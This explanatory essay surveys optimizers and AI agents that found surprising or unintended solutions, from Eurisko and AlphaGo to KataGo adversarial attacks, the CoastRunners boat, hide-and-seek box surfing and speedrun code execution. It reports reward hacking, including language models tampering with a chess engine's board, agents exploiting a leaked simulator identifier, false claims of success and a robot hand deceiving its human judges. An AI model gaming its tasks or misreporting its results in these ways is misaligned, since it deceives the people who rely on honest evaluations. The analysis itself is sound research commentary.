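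Ready-made simulators can have the same problem. Taylor and Massey, in *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers*, rebuilt Sims's system with an off-the-shelf physics engine and pointed out deficiencies as well as uses. The video game NERO also used a bought-in engine. Its evolving robots were supposed to learn to walk around walls, but a little-known bug in the engine let them wiggle up the walls instead.

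Another approach is to vary the test conditions, so that a trick that works in only one setting no longer scores well. Thompson planned to test each circuit on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. The chips could run at the same time, so the search would take no longer, but it would need ten times as many chips and a heat pump for each one. Thompson did not consider success certain, because no set of ten chips covers every combination of conditions.

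Adding random noise to the test is an easier way to vary the conditions. Thompson did a mild version of this by shuffling the test tones, so that a circuit couldn't score by learning their order. But noise hides the small improvements that evolution depends on, and Thompson warns that the scoring has to be accurate enough to detect them. Averaging over longer tests would recover the accuracy, but halving the random error takes about four times as long, so Thompson's experiment would have taken two or three months instead of two or three weeks.

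Noise works best against exploits that need exact conditions. It would have done little about the twitching swimmers, because each time step would still multiply the spring's energy by more than 1 even if the steps varied randomly in length.

The designer can also restrict what the optimizer may build. A common clock and strict rules about connections would have forced Thompson's circuit to behave like ordinary digital logic, so an engineer could have understood it and moved it to another chip. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints make circuits easier to understand, but point out that constraints also remove the advantages of unconventional design. Thompson's circuit probably took up much less silicon than a human designer would have needed for the same task, by using effects that the usual rules are meant to suppress.

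## Legitimate strategies that surprised human experts

Thompson's tone-detecting circuit worked in a way no engineer would have chosen. Similar cases in games and mathematics are easier to judge, because human experts had already studied the problems and had firm opinions about what made a good solution.

### A fleet of slow, armoured ships

Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, wrote a program called Eurisko that looked for new concepts and rules of thumb by modifying the ones it already had. In 1981 he applied it to Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament version of the science-fiction game Traveller. Each player designed a fleet of up to 100 warships on a budget of a trillion credits, and the fleets fought in pairs. The paper *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) reports about 50 parameters per ship with roughly ten possible values each, which gives around 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship. Tactics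 mattered little once a battle began, so the better-designed fleet usually won.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game, such as armour and agility, along with a conventional starting fleet of 20 large ships. Eurisko changed the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and compared the winner with the loser. It turned the differences into candidate design rules, tested them against earlier battles, and used the ones that held up to guide the next changes. Every morning Lenat deleted rules that looked wrong and rewarded promising ones. Eurisko simulated some 10,000 battles before the tournament, according to Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*.

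Most of the other players brought about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. The game's designers had modelled the problem mathematically and also concluded that about 20 giants would be best. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, and 75 of them were slow, heavily armoured vessels with many small missile weapons. Lenat describes how a typical battle went:

| Exchanges of fire | Conventional ships left | Eurisko's ships left |
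|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |
| 5 | 0 | not given |

In the first exchange, Eurisko's side lost three times as many ships as its opponent, but this was only 16% of its fleet, while the opponent lost 25%. The gap widened as the opponent had fewer guns left to fire.

Other parts of the design depended on odd details of the rules. When a ship took a crew hit, its crew fell to the next power of ten below the current number, so a crew of 82 became 10. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave each one a crew of 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

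The fleet also included one tiny ship that ordinary weapons could not hit. Eurisko found this idea when a lifeboat was the only survivor of a simulated battle and the enemy fired at it round after round without effect. The rules allowed ships behind the front line to repair themselves, so a losing fleet could leave the tiny ship in front, repair all the others and start again. In the final, Lenat explained this to the opponent, who did a few calculations and surrendered without fighting.

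Eurisko won decisively, but the tournament, which Johnson describes as a national championship, was one of three that year, with no play-off between the winners.

### Why the organizers changed the rules

Lenat reports that the tournament's directors were chagrined to see such a bizarre fleet win. Housman, who ran tournament play, raised practical concerns in a draft of proposed changes, *TRILLION CREDIT SQUADRON Tournament Rules Modifications* (1982). He complains that one game had reached 550 rounds without a result. Missiles weighed nothing and never ran out, some ships were statistically impossible to hit, and players were buying weapons just to absorb damage. Housman proposed limiting the missiles, giving every shot at a small fighter some chance of hitting, and banning repairs. According to Lenat, the organizers did ban repairs, which made the tiny ship nearly useless.

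Lenat calls Eurisko's discoveries "loopholes" and admits that most of them have little to do with real naval design. Whether they are loopholes in the stricter sense depends on who set the task. Lenat asked for a legal fleet that would win the tournament, and Eurisko produced one, so for him the fleet was a legitimate surprise. The organizers wanted a contest between plausible warships that would finish in a reasonable time, but their rules didn't ensure one, and the fleet exploited that gap. Changing the rules was a sensible response and didn't imply that anyone had cheated.

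Lenat told Johnson that the organizers announced the final rules for 1982 only about a week before the tournament. Many of the old designs were now illegal or useless, but Eurisko had also derived more general principles, including that the best choice in this game is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme. Its new fleet was mostly very fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat says that the organizers then threatened to discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won in 1983, so it did not return.

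Lenat credits himself with 60% of the first win and Eurisko with 40%, and says that neither could have won alone. That split is hard to check because most of the details come from Lenat. According to LessWrong, the code stayed unreleased until his death in 2023, so for four decades other researchers could not rerun the search. Housman's draft at least confirms that missile-armed ships nicknamed "Rocks" had beaten the sleek "Star Destroyers" that many people expected to win.

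Eurisko also found at least one plain loophole in its own system for giving credit. It assigned each rule of thumb a worth of up to 1,000, and one new rule soon reached 999. Lenat was excited and looked closer. Johnson explains that the rule searched for the most valuable new concepts and entered its own name as their creator. A major discovery could have earned the same score, so Lenat learned what had happened only by reading what the rule did.

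### How AlphaGo reached move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, played five games of Go against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo played a shoulder hit on the fifth line, placing a stone diagonally above one of Lee's stones to press Lee's stone towards the edge of the board.

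AlphaGo played a move on the fifth line that players normally avoid so far from the edge. *The move that taught a machine to dream*, an annotated account of the game, explains that classical theory considers a fifth-line stone too high to fight for territory and too low to build influence over the centre. The move also invites the opponent to take solid territory along the fourth line. Fan Hui, a European champion who had lost to AlphaGo and then advised its developers, did not understand the move at first, but after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with AlphaGo's other stones. Google later reported that, according to its data, the chance of a human playing the move was 1 in 10,000.

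This low figure came from the same system that chose the move. AlphaGo had a policy network, which DeepMind first trained to predict human experts' moves, and a value network, which estimated who would win from a given position. DeepMind trained the value network on games the program played against itself, so its estimates did not depend on what human players considered proper.

A search procedure combined the two. AlphaGo explored possible continuations thousands of times, and in a slightly simplified form it chose which move to explore next by the highest value of

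Q + cP√N / (1 + n).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the policy network's probability for it, N is the total number of explorations from this position, n is the number that began with this move, and c is a constant. The second term directs the search towards moves a human might play, but it shrinks as the search explores them.

Suppose the most natural move has a probability of 0.5, the strange one has 0.0001, and their Q values are equal. The search will not try the strange move until 0.5 / (1 + n) falls below 0.0001, which happens after it has explored the natural move about 5,000 times. If the strange move is no better, the search will explore the natural move roughly another 5,000 times before trying the strange one again. If it is much better, its Q value rises and the search soon returns to it. *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* points out that move 37 must have had a very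 high estimated value to overcome such a low probability.

AlphaGo's knowledge of human play made it less likely to choose the move, but looking ahead outweighed that. A scorer that compared AlphaGo's moves with those of professionals would have marked this one wrong, just as some benchmarks mark valid solutions wrong. AlphaGo won the game and went on to win the match four games to one. Someone who knew how strong AlphaGo was could have predicted that win without predicting the move.

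Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities. In a comment published by Google DeepMind, Lee says that this move changed that view: "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." But rarity alone is a poor sign of creativity or quality, since many moves that a human would almost never play are terrible. Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which Lee won, was also a 1 in 10,000 move by Google's estimate.

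### What players learned from the programs

Human players would have had little to gain from studying AlphaGo if move 37 had been a lucky oddity. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) looked for AlphaGo's effects in more than 5.8 million moves that professional players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman Go program to estimate the quality of each move and counted a decision as novel if it had not appeared in earlier games.

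Shin and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI may have improved human play, and that the improvement was associated with more novelty. This would fit with the programs having shown professionals that some of their rules were too strict. However, the study was not an experiment, and other things changed for professionals over the same years. Using a program as the judge is also somewhat circular, because a player who memorizes a program's top-rated moves will score well whether or not they understand them. Those moves are still probably good, given how reliably such programs beat people.

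Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested more directly whether experts can learn concepts from a program. They used AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo that mastered chess by playing against itself, without any human games. They searched the network for patterns that correspond to chess concepts, then found positions that illustrate each one. Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions and studied AlphaZero's moves, and all four did better when they tried again with new positions.

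The study had only four players, so it cannot show how much others would benefit, or how much of the benefit came from practice rather than from the concepts themselves. But it does make it less likely that AlphaZero's unusual moves are good for reasons no human could grasp. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero may contain chess knowledge that people don't yet have but could learn.

### A surprise that anyone can check

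In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The conjecture had been open since 1939.

The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another of the same length using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. A map's Jacobian determinant is computed from its rates of change. If the determinant isn't zero at a given point, the map can be reversed near that point, because different inputs there always give different outputs. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the whole map can be reversed by another polynomial map.

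Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a map for which this fails. With u as shorthand for 1 + xy, it sends the numbers x, y and z to

F₁ = u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z.

The determinant is −2 everywhere. The map nevertheless sends three different points to the same place:

| x | y | z | F₁ | F₂ | F₃ |
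|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3/2 | 13/2 | −1/4 | 0 | 0 |

A map that gives different inputs the same output can't be reversed, so this disproves the conjecture in three dimensions, and therefore in all higher ones. It remains open in two dimensions.

A reader can check the table with pencil and paper in a few minutes. The determinant takes longer by hand, but the calculation is routine and a computer does it almost instantly. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used a proof checker to verify the map within about a day of the announcement, as described in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

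Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao notes that the determinant of a map of this size could have about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant one, all of which must be zero. A polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the map's three components together have 360 to adjust. Tao therefore considers it highly unlikely that brute force would have found the example.

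Mathematicians soon worked out why the example exists. Tao's explanation starts by multiplying a linear polynomial L by a quadratic polynomial Q to get a cubic. A typical cubic is a product of three linear factors, and any one of them can be L, with the product of the other two as Q. Three different pairs therefore give the same cubic, which is why three points end up in the same place.

Tao requires L and Q to have no common root so that the multiplication is reversible nearby. A small change to the cubic then moves its roots only slightly, so one can still tell which root came from L. The remaining step is to show that the permitted pairs, cut down to three dimensions, form a disguised copy of ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves this by calculation for one way of cutting them down, but has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation.

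van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, took a different approach. Van den Essen had worked on the conjecture since 1985 and could not tell how anyone would have arrived at Alpöge's map. A former student, Stefan Maubach, gave the first clue by drawing attention to its third component, which factors into x(2 − 3xy − x²z). No component of a reversible polynomial map can be factored like this. Van den Essen therefore looked for a map with a constant determinant and a similar third component, made the simplest choice at each step, and reached essentially the same map by elementary algebra.

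The derivation makes the counterexample look much less surprising, but it benefits from hindsight. Van den Essen knew that a solution existed and what part of it looked like. Without that knowledge, most people would have had little reason to pursue this line of algebra over many others. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) has already built on the explanations to construct more examples in every dimension above two.

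Accepting the result did not require any of this later understanding. The map would refute the conjecture even if Claude Fable 5 had produced it by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. There is no such short proof that move 37 was a good move. AlphaGo's win shows that the move did not ruin its position against Lee, but the win also depended on every other move in the game, including Lee's mistakes. A better test would be to play on from the same position many times, with move 37 and with the usual alternatives, and compare the results, although this would still measure the move only against the players in the test.

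### Beating KataGo without playing well

KataGo is a freely available Go program that plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat it, and these won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The programs used legal moves but did not play Go well. They won by leading KataGo into serious blunders.

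In the best-known form of the attack, the attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a closed loop. The attacker then gradually surrounds the loop. A human player would notice the danger and secure the loop, but KataGo treats it as safe until it is too late to save. The attacker captures the whole loop, which is usually enough to win.

The attacker's wins over KataGo are a legitimate surprise, since its task was to win and it kept to the rules. But they are very weak evidence of skill at Go, because the attacker had learned to exploit one opponent's weakness rather than to play the game well. Its win rate would still place it far above every human professional, and someone who knew only the scores could not tell its wins from AlphaGo's.

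Testing a surprising strategy against other opponents is an obvious precaution, but the choice of opponents matters. Wang and colleagues found that the attack also worked on other superhuman Go programs without any further training. Tests against several of these programs could therefore have made the attacker look brilliant, but they would not have been independent checks, because the programs shared the weakness it exploited. The attacker's moves were more revealing, and human experts who studied them learned to use the attack without a computer's help and consistently beat superhuman programs.

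A surprising move can look the same whether it is a deep idea, a blunder or a trick, so judging it requires a check that doesn't rely on the assumptions of the player or the opponent. The Jacobian counterexample can be checked with arithmetic. In Go, the closest equivalent is to test the move against varied opponents and explain it in a way that a person can follow on the board.

Defending KataGo raised the same problem. The natural remedy is adversarial training, in which the program practises against the attack until it stops losing. Wang and colleagues found that versions of KataGo trained this way still had the core weakness. They had learned to answer known examples of the attack, but not to judge encircled groups correctly in general. A defended program may therefore do very well against the old attacker and still lose to a new one, so a fair test of the defence has to include an attacker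 that trains against the defended version.

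## Game-playing agents that scored without playing as intended

The programs that beat KataGo won despite playing Go poorly. Other agents have earned high scores in games while ignoring the contest. The best-known cases, from 2013 to 2019, did much to make reward hacking widely known, probably because anyone can watch a boat going in circles and see that something is wrong.

### The boat in the lagoon

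In 2016 OpenAI was training agents on a range of video games, including the boat race CoastRunners. Most people would say the aim is to finish quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. OpenAI used this score as the agent's reward.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent playing a boat-racing game. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and keep knocking over the same three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% more than human players on average, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

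In CoastRunners, a high score indicated good racing only if the player was trying to race. Score had seemed a fair measure of winning because the targets lay along the route, so a boat that raced would also earn points. OpenAI was confident enough of this to include the game in an internal benchmark of how well agents could race, and Dharna and colleagues point out that using a game's own score was the usual convention. Judged by score alone, a boat that never finished would have ranked above a human player.

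Rewarding agents only for winning would rule out exploits like the one in the lagoon, but in some games an untrained agent would never win. To win NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface, which agents almost never manage. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which also counts smaller achievements such as killing monsters and collecting gold. In a 2021 competition, according to Dharna and colleagues, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster.

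OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. That seems likely, since a person can easily see that a boat circling in a lagoon, on fire, isn't winning the race. Feedback works less well when the judge can't see the failure. In a 2017 experiment that Dharna and colleagues recount, people compared video clips of a robot hand and chose the one where it came closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from that angle. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

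### The program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that infers what counts as winning in old Nintendo games. Tom Murphy was trying to avoid writing a reward himself. The program was real, although the paper appeared at a joke conference on April Fools' Day.

Murphy first played a game briefly while the program recorded the console's 2,048 bytes of memory. The program then looked for combinations of bytes that tended to rise during play, such as the score, the level number or Mario's position on the screen. It treated raising those numbers as winning. To play, it tried many sequences of button presses on a simulated console, compared the results, then went back and played the most promising one.

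The program completed the first level of Super Mario Bros. every time. It exploited a bug that counts Mario as stomping on an enemy whenever he is moving downwards, even when the enemy is above him.

The program played Tetris badly. The player has to pack falling pieces into complete rows, but placing a piece also earns a few points, so the program stacked pieces as fast as it could and never completed a row. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it paused and never resumed. Every other option it tested presumably led to the end of the game, whereas pausing preserved the numbers it had.

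Pausing was more useful in Bubble Bobble. On its last life, the program paused for about a thousand frames until its search happened on a good sequence of moves, then resumed and killed three monsters. Murphy suspects that pausing scored as modest progress because some numbers in memory, such as the position in the music, kept rising.

The program could pause the game because it built its play from short sequences of button presses in a recording of its designer, Murphy, playing. Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus, and the same button pauses the game. He disliked simply banning the button and suggested letting the program skip a turn instead.

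*Winning at All Cost* (2025) reports that language models instructed not to lose at tic-tac-toe frequently quit the game rather than make a move that might lead to a loss. Quitting literally satisfies that instruction, so the wording is at least partly at fault.

### Two exploits in Q\*bert

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while enemies chase them. In *Back to Basics*, Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018) trained agents on this and seven other Atari games with a simple form of artificial evolution. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each one play, and combined the 50 highest scorers into the next round's starting network. The search produced two strange ways of scoring in Q\*bert.

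One agent used only the game's ordinary rules. It collected some points, then stopped trying to finish the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was right beside it and jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed it to its death. The agent lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra one, so it kept repeating the trick.

Some training setups end a run when the agent first dies. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let the run continue so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives, and in doing so they unknowingly helped the agent learn one such strategy, the suicide loop. The loop is a good solution for scoring points, and is a loophole only if the aim is to complete levels.

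The other exploit used a bug. After completing the first level, the agent hopped between platforms seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the next level. The platforms began to blink, and the agent gained close to a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not know why this happened.

The agent couldn't trigger the bug reliably. In 30 test games with the same network and slightly different starts, 22 ended with a low score. The average was 263,242, but probably no game scored close to that, since a few were near a million and the rest were far below. The other two training runs averaged about 16,700 and 5,100.

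A programmer could fix the blinking platforms without changing the intended game, but stopping the suicide loop would mean changing either the game's rules or what the agent gets points for.

Researchers who trained agents to fight small battles in StarCraft II told Dharna and colleagues about two problems. They rewarded the agents for damaging enemy units or their shields, but some units' shields regenerate. The agents learned to put off killing those units, let the shields regenerate and damage them again. In other early experiments, which didn't reward damage, the agents ran out of the area where the training software controlled them, and StarCraft's built-in computer player took over and fought the battle for them. The rewards were rising, so the researchers thought training was going to plan until they watched the games.

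### Hide-and-seek, stage by stage

An OpenAI study of simulated hide-and-seek produced the longest series of surprises. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) put one to three hiders and one to three seekers in an arena with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could move, grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

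Each game lasted 240 time steps. The seekers could not act during the first 96, which gave the hiders time to prepare, and no agent earned any reward in that phase. After that, each hider received +1 at every step when all the hiders were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. Agents received no reward for touching a box or a ramp.

The teams learned by playing against each other, so every improvement by one team gave the other a new problem to solve. The table shows roughly how many training episodes had passed when each strategy appeared.

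| Stage | New strategy | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and lock them | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to jump into the forts | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders lock the ramps far away from the fort | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the fort | 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | after stage 5 |

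Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had predicted the hiding, the chasing and the forts. They also thought that locking away the ramps would be the last stage, since it seemed to leave the seekers without any tools. The next stage did not appear for some 270 million episodes, more than twice as long as the first four stages had taken together. If the experiment had stopped at 200 million episodes, the prediction would have seemed right.

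The seekers then began "box surfing". A seeker dragged a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the fort. A real person couldn't do this, but the simulated agents moved by applying a force directly to themselves, whether or not they were touching the ground. So when an agent held on to the box beneath it, the box moved too.

Dharna and colleagues describe surfing as a bug in the physics simulator, but they quote an explanation based on how the agents move. The OpenAI team had chosen a convenient way for agents to move on the floor and hadn't considered what it would allow on top of a box.

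The hiders responded by learning to lock every box in advance, but their reward kept falling even after that, probably because teams of one or two often ran out of time to lock everything.

The agents also exploited the edges of the arena and the physics of collisions. In an early version without boundaries, hiders picked up something to hide behind and kept running. The team added walls and a penalty of −10 for going too far outside the play area. Hiders also found a way to push a ramp through the outer wall, out of the seekers' reach, by forcing it into a corner at the right angle. According to Packt Hub, seekers learned to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

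Baker and colleagues count surfing as one of the six stages of increasingly sophisticated strategy that make up their main result. In the discussion, they also list it among the "unwanted behaviors" they hope future environments will avoid. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the seekers had to combine a ramp and a box in a new way, but what they learned would not work in the real world.

In a variant of the game where the hiders had to protect food from the seekers, they found an unexpected strategy that didn't rely on odd physics. The researchers expected them to build a large fort around as much of the food as possible. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes, which Baker and colleagues call "completely surprising to us". The rules stopped the seekers from acting during that phase but didn't stop anyone from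 moving them. The strategy was legitimate because it kept the food safe and broke no rule.

The researchers also varied a penalty for hiders who went near the walls. Without the penalty, the hiders learned to trap the seekers twice as fast. When it applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long. The hiders still had a reason to trap the seekers, though, and they learned to do it by staying near the middle and using a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

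### Language models against a chess engine

The hide-and-seek agents began with no knowledge of their game, but language models have already learned the rules of chess, so it is more striking when they win by means other than legal moves. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, told seven models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any of them. According to Fortune (2025), the models entered their moves through a command line, which also let them act on the computer running the game.

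Palisade ran hundreds of games with each model between 10 January and 13 February. According to TIME, OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere with the game in 37% of its trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. Only these two models tried without a hint from the researchers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only when the researchers suggested it, and OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini never tried. The only other model tested was Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview.

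The wording of the task may have mattered even without an explicit hint. The prompt told the models to win against "a powerful chess engine", and The Decoder reports that the researchers thought the word "powerful" might have been enough to make o1-preview stop playing as intended. Testing this would require comparing prompts that differ only in that word. In one game, o1-preview wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game".

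Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that the percentages were approximate because companies can change their models without telling anyone. Palisade excluded early tests in which o1-preview interfered more often, because the rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI changed the model's safeguards. R1 had less time to think than o1-preview because of heavy demand, so the study may underestimate how often R1 could have succeeded.

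Carl Bergstrom, a biologist at the University of Washington, objected that the setup invited this behaviour. López, in *A Pair of AI Models Purportedly Acquired Consciousness and Cheated at Chess*, quotes him as saying that "it's anthropomorphizing wildly" to call it cheating when a model solves its task with the moves available to it, which here included changing the board. López adds that the models probably lacked proper instructions to play legal chess, and that breaking an explicit rule would have been a more serious failure.

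Palisade's researchers instead emphasize how the models were trained. They say o1-preview and R1 "hack the benchmark by default", meaning without anyone suggesting it. Both models had learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model works by trial and error and is rewarded for solving problems. Ladish argues that rewarding models for solving difficult problems trains them "to be relentless". This explanation doesn't fully answer Bergstrom, because a model that acts without a hint may still have misunderstood what it was allowed to do.

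But the setup can't be the whole explanation, because o1 and o3-mini were given the same task and never interfered. TIME notes that this could be because OpenAI made its models less deceptive in general, or only because it blocked this kind of exploit in narrow tests like this one.

Later work supports parts of both arguments. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, who regard the chess test as a toy setting, compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning on eight other tasks. The trained models exploited flaws in the tasks 32% to 170% more often, which fits Palisade's explanation. Explicitly telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced the behaviour, as Bergstrom's objection would suggest, but did not eliminate it.

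It is fair to call the chess result cheating if the rules of chess were part of the task, but if the prompt was the only rule, the models found a loophole. Who is to blame is a separate dispute.

### A drone game in 2026

Newer game-based tests still have these problems. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 language models design drones for a simulated war zone. Each agent could send up to 200 drones on trial missions, in at most ten batches, before submitting a final design. The simulator then flew 1,000 drones of that design and counted the survivors.

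The game tests whether agents can tell a cause from a coincidence. In one scenario, a working antenna reveals a drone to the enemy, so the drones that come back tend to have broken antennas. An agent that sees only the returning drones may decide to strengthen the antenna, which makes things worse.

Some agents probed the simulator's interface and found an identifier that the designers had accidentally left visible, which they used to work out which scenario they were in. On the trials with this leak, the survival rate rose by an average of 18.5 percentage points. That is more than the gap between the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, which reached 68.0% overall, and the best possible designs, which would reach 78% to 85%, depending on the scenario. Chen and colleagues patched the leak, but an evaluator who missed it could easily have mistaken the higher survival rate for skill at causal reasoning.

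In 39 sessions, agents also declared success for designs whose survival rate was well below the threshold for winning. These claims didn't earn them a win, because the simulator measured survival separately from what the agents wrote. Only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for the causal reasoning in their written reports, and those scores were close to zero even for winning designs, so most of the wins probably came from trial and error.

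## Speedrunners and the hidden routes in old video games

OpenAI's researchers thought agents had found all the strategies in hide-and-seek long before the seekers began to surf on boxes. Old video games let us measure much longer delays. The program on a Super Mario World cartridge has not changed since 1990, and players have kept searching it for new routes. Any route they find was there from the start, so the discovery date shows how long it stayed hidden.

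Speedrunning is the hobby of finishing a video game as fast as possible. *A Brief History of Speedrunning*, from Read-Only Memory, traces much of its culture to the 1993 shooting game Doom. Runners film their attempts, and websites rank the times. Some players, known as glitch hunters, look for programming errors that might shorten a run. They often use an emulator, a program that imitates the console on an ordinary computer. It lets them stop the game at any frame, which is a sixtieth of a second, inspect its memory, and go back to an earlier point to try something else.

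The makers of a tool-assisted run work out the button presses frame by frame and then play the whole list back. GamesRadar+'s *A new Super Mario Bros speedrun world record* describes the result as theoretically perfect according to the current understanding of the game. A newly discovered glitch can make such a run obsolete.

### How a switch becomes an instruction

A console's memory holds only numbers, including object positions, scores and instructions for the processor. On the Super Nintendo, which runs Super Mario World, nothing prevents the processor from treating a position as an instruction if an error sends it to the wrong place in memory. Arbitrary code execution means exploiting this to run instructions of the player's choice. In Digital Trends' *How Zelda*, a runner called dannyb explains that it requires fine control over some region of memory and a way to send the processor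 there.

A German player called Masterjun did this in a tool-assisted run of Super Mario World in April 2013, and explained the method on TASVideos, an archive of such runs. In outline, it works like this:

1. The game keeps a table of what to draw. Each small object has four numbers: its horizontal position, its vertical position, the number of its picture, and its properties. The player can change the first two by moving the object.
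2. The player stuns a flying question-mark block in an unusual way. This makes the game create object number 250, which doesn't exist.
3. The game looks up where the code for object 250 is stored. There is no proper entry, and the address it gets lies inside the drawing table.
4. The processor starts to run the drawing table as if it were a program. Eventually it reaches the entry for a P-switch, a button that Mario can carry around.
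5. The P-switch's numbers form an instruction to jump to the part of memory where the console records which buttons the players are holding. Those buttons then become the program.

The P-switch has to stand at exactly the right spot for this to work:

| Number | In the drawing table | As an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 76 | horizontal position | jump to the following address |
| 24 | vertical position | second part of the address |
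| 66 | picture of a P-switch | first part of the address |

The address is 66 × 256 + 24 = 16,920, where the controller data begins. A vertical position of 25 also works, because it skips only the first number of that data. Masterjun needed a P-switch because its picture has the number 66, and players have almost no way to change an object's picture.

Each button contributes one binary digit, so a combination of buttons represents a number. Holding B, Select, Up and Right on the first controller gives 169, which the processor reads as an instruction to load the next number. Masterjun's program stored 24 as the game's current mode and 8 as the current cutscene, which starts the credits. The program would take 11 numbers if written out directly, but the controllers supply only eight at a time, so Masterjun spread it over four frames, using instructions that made the processor wait for new input.

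Most of the run is preparation, which looks aimless to someone who doesn't know the plan. New objects take the highest free place in the table, but the P-switch needs a low one, so Mario first creates five copies of Yoshi, the dinosaur he rides, to fill the higher places. The extra Yoshis then make a mushroom he needs appear in the wrong place, so he has to get rid of four of them.

### From an hour to 41 seconds

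Even the best players need at least an hour to finish Super Mario World without glitches, according to VICE's *Watch Someone Beat Super Mario World in 55 Seconds*. A tool-assisted run that uses ordinary glitches and shortcuts takes just under ten minutes, according to TASVideos' *Publication History of Super Mario World*.

A player called anta found the first jump to the credits by early 2012, more than 20 years after the game's release. The jump required the right random numbers and many correctly placed objects. In a forum thread with Wyster and Masterjun, another player guessed that the chance of it happening by accident was something like one in a billion. Masterjun's April 2013 run took about 100 seconds, 56 seconds faster than Masterjun's previous run (TASVideos, 2013).

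The next big improvement came from making Yoshi eat a Charging Chuck, a large enemy he was never supposed to eat. *Submission #4315* (Masterjun, 2014) explains that the game's data marks Chucks as giving Mario a power-up when Yoshi eats them. This didn't matter in normal play because Yoshi's tongue passes straight through them. But if Mario and Yoshi take the same coin at the same moment, the tongue is left holding an empty place in the object table. A Chuck that appears in that place ends up on the tongue. The game then looks up the effect of a power-up that doesn't exist and sends the processor to an address with no memory behind it. As in the airline's ticket policy, the problem came from combining two details that were each harmless alone.

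With no memory to read, the processor keeps reading whatever number was last on its wiring. Masterjun chose which buttons to press so that the resulting accidental instructions led to the controller data. Doomsday31415, BrunoVisnadi and Masterjun (2019), in *Submission #6432*, call one of these steps a miracle because a useful instruction appears where the processor would otherwise fail. Their version was 0.3 seconds faster and took 23,139 "rerecords", or returns to a saved point to try again.

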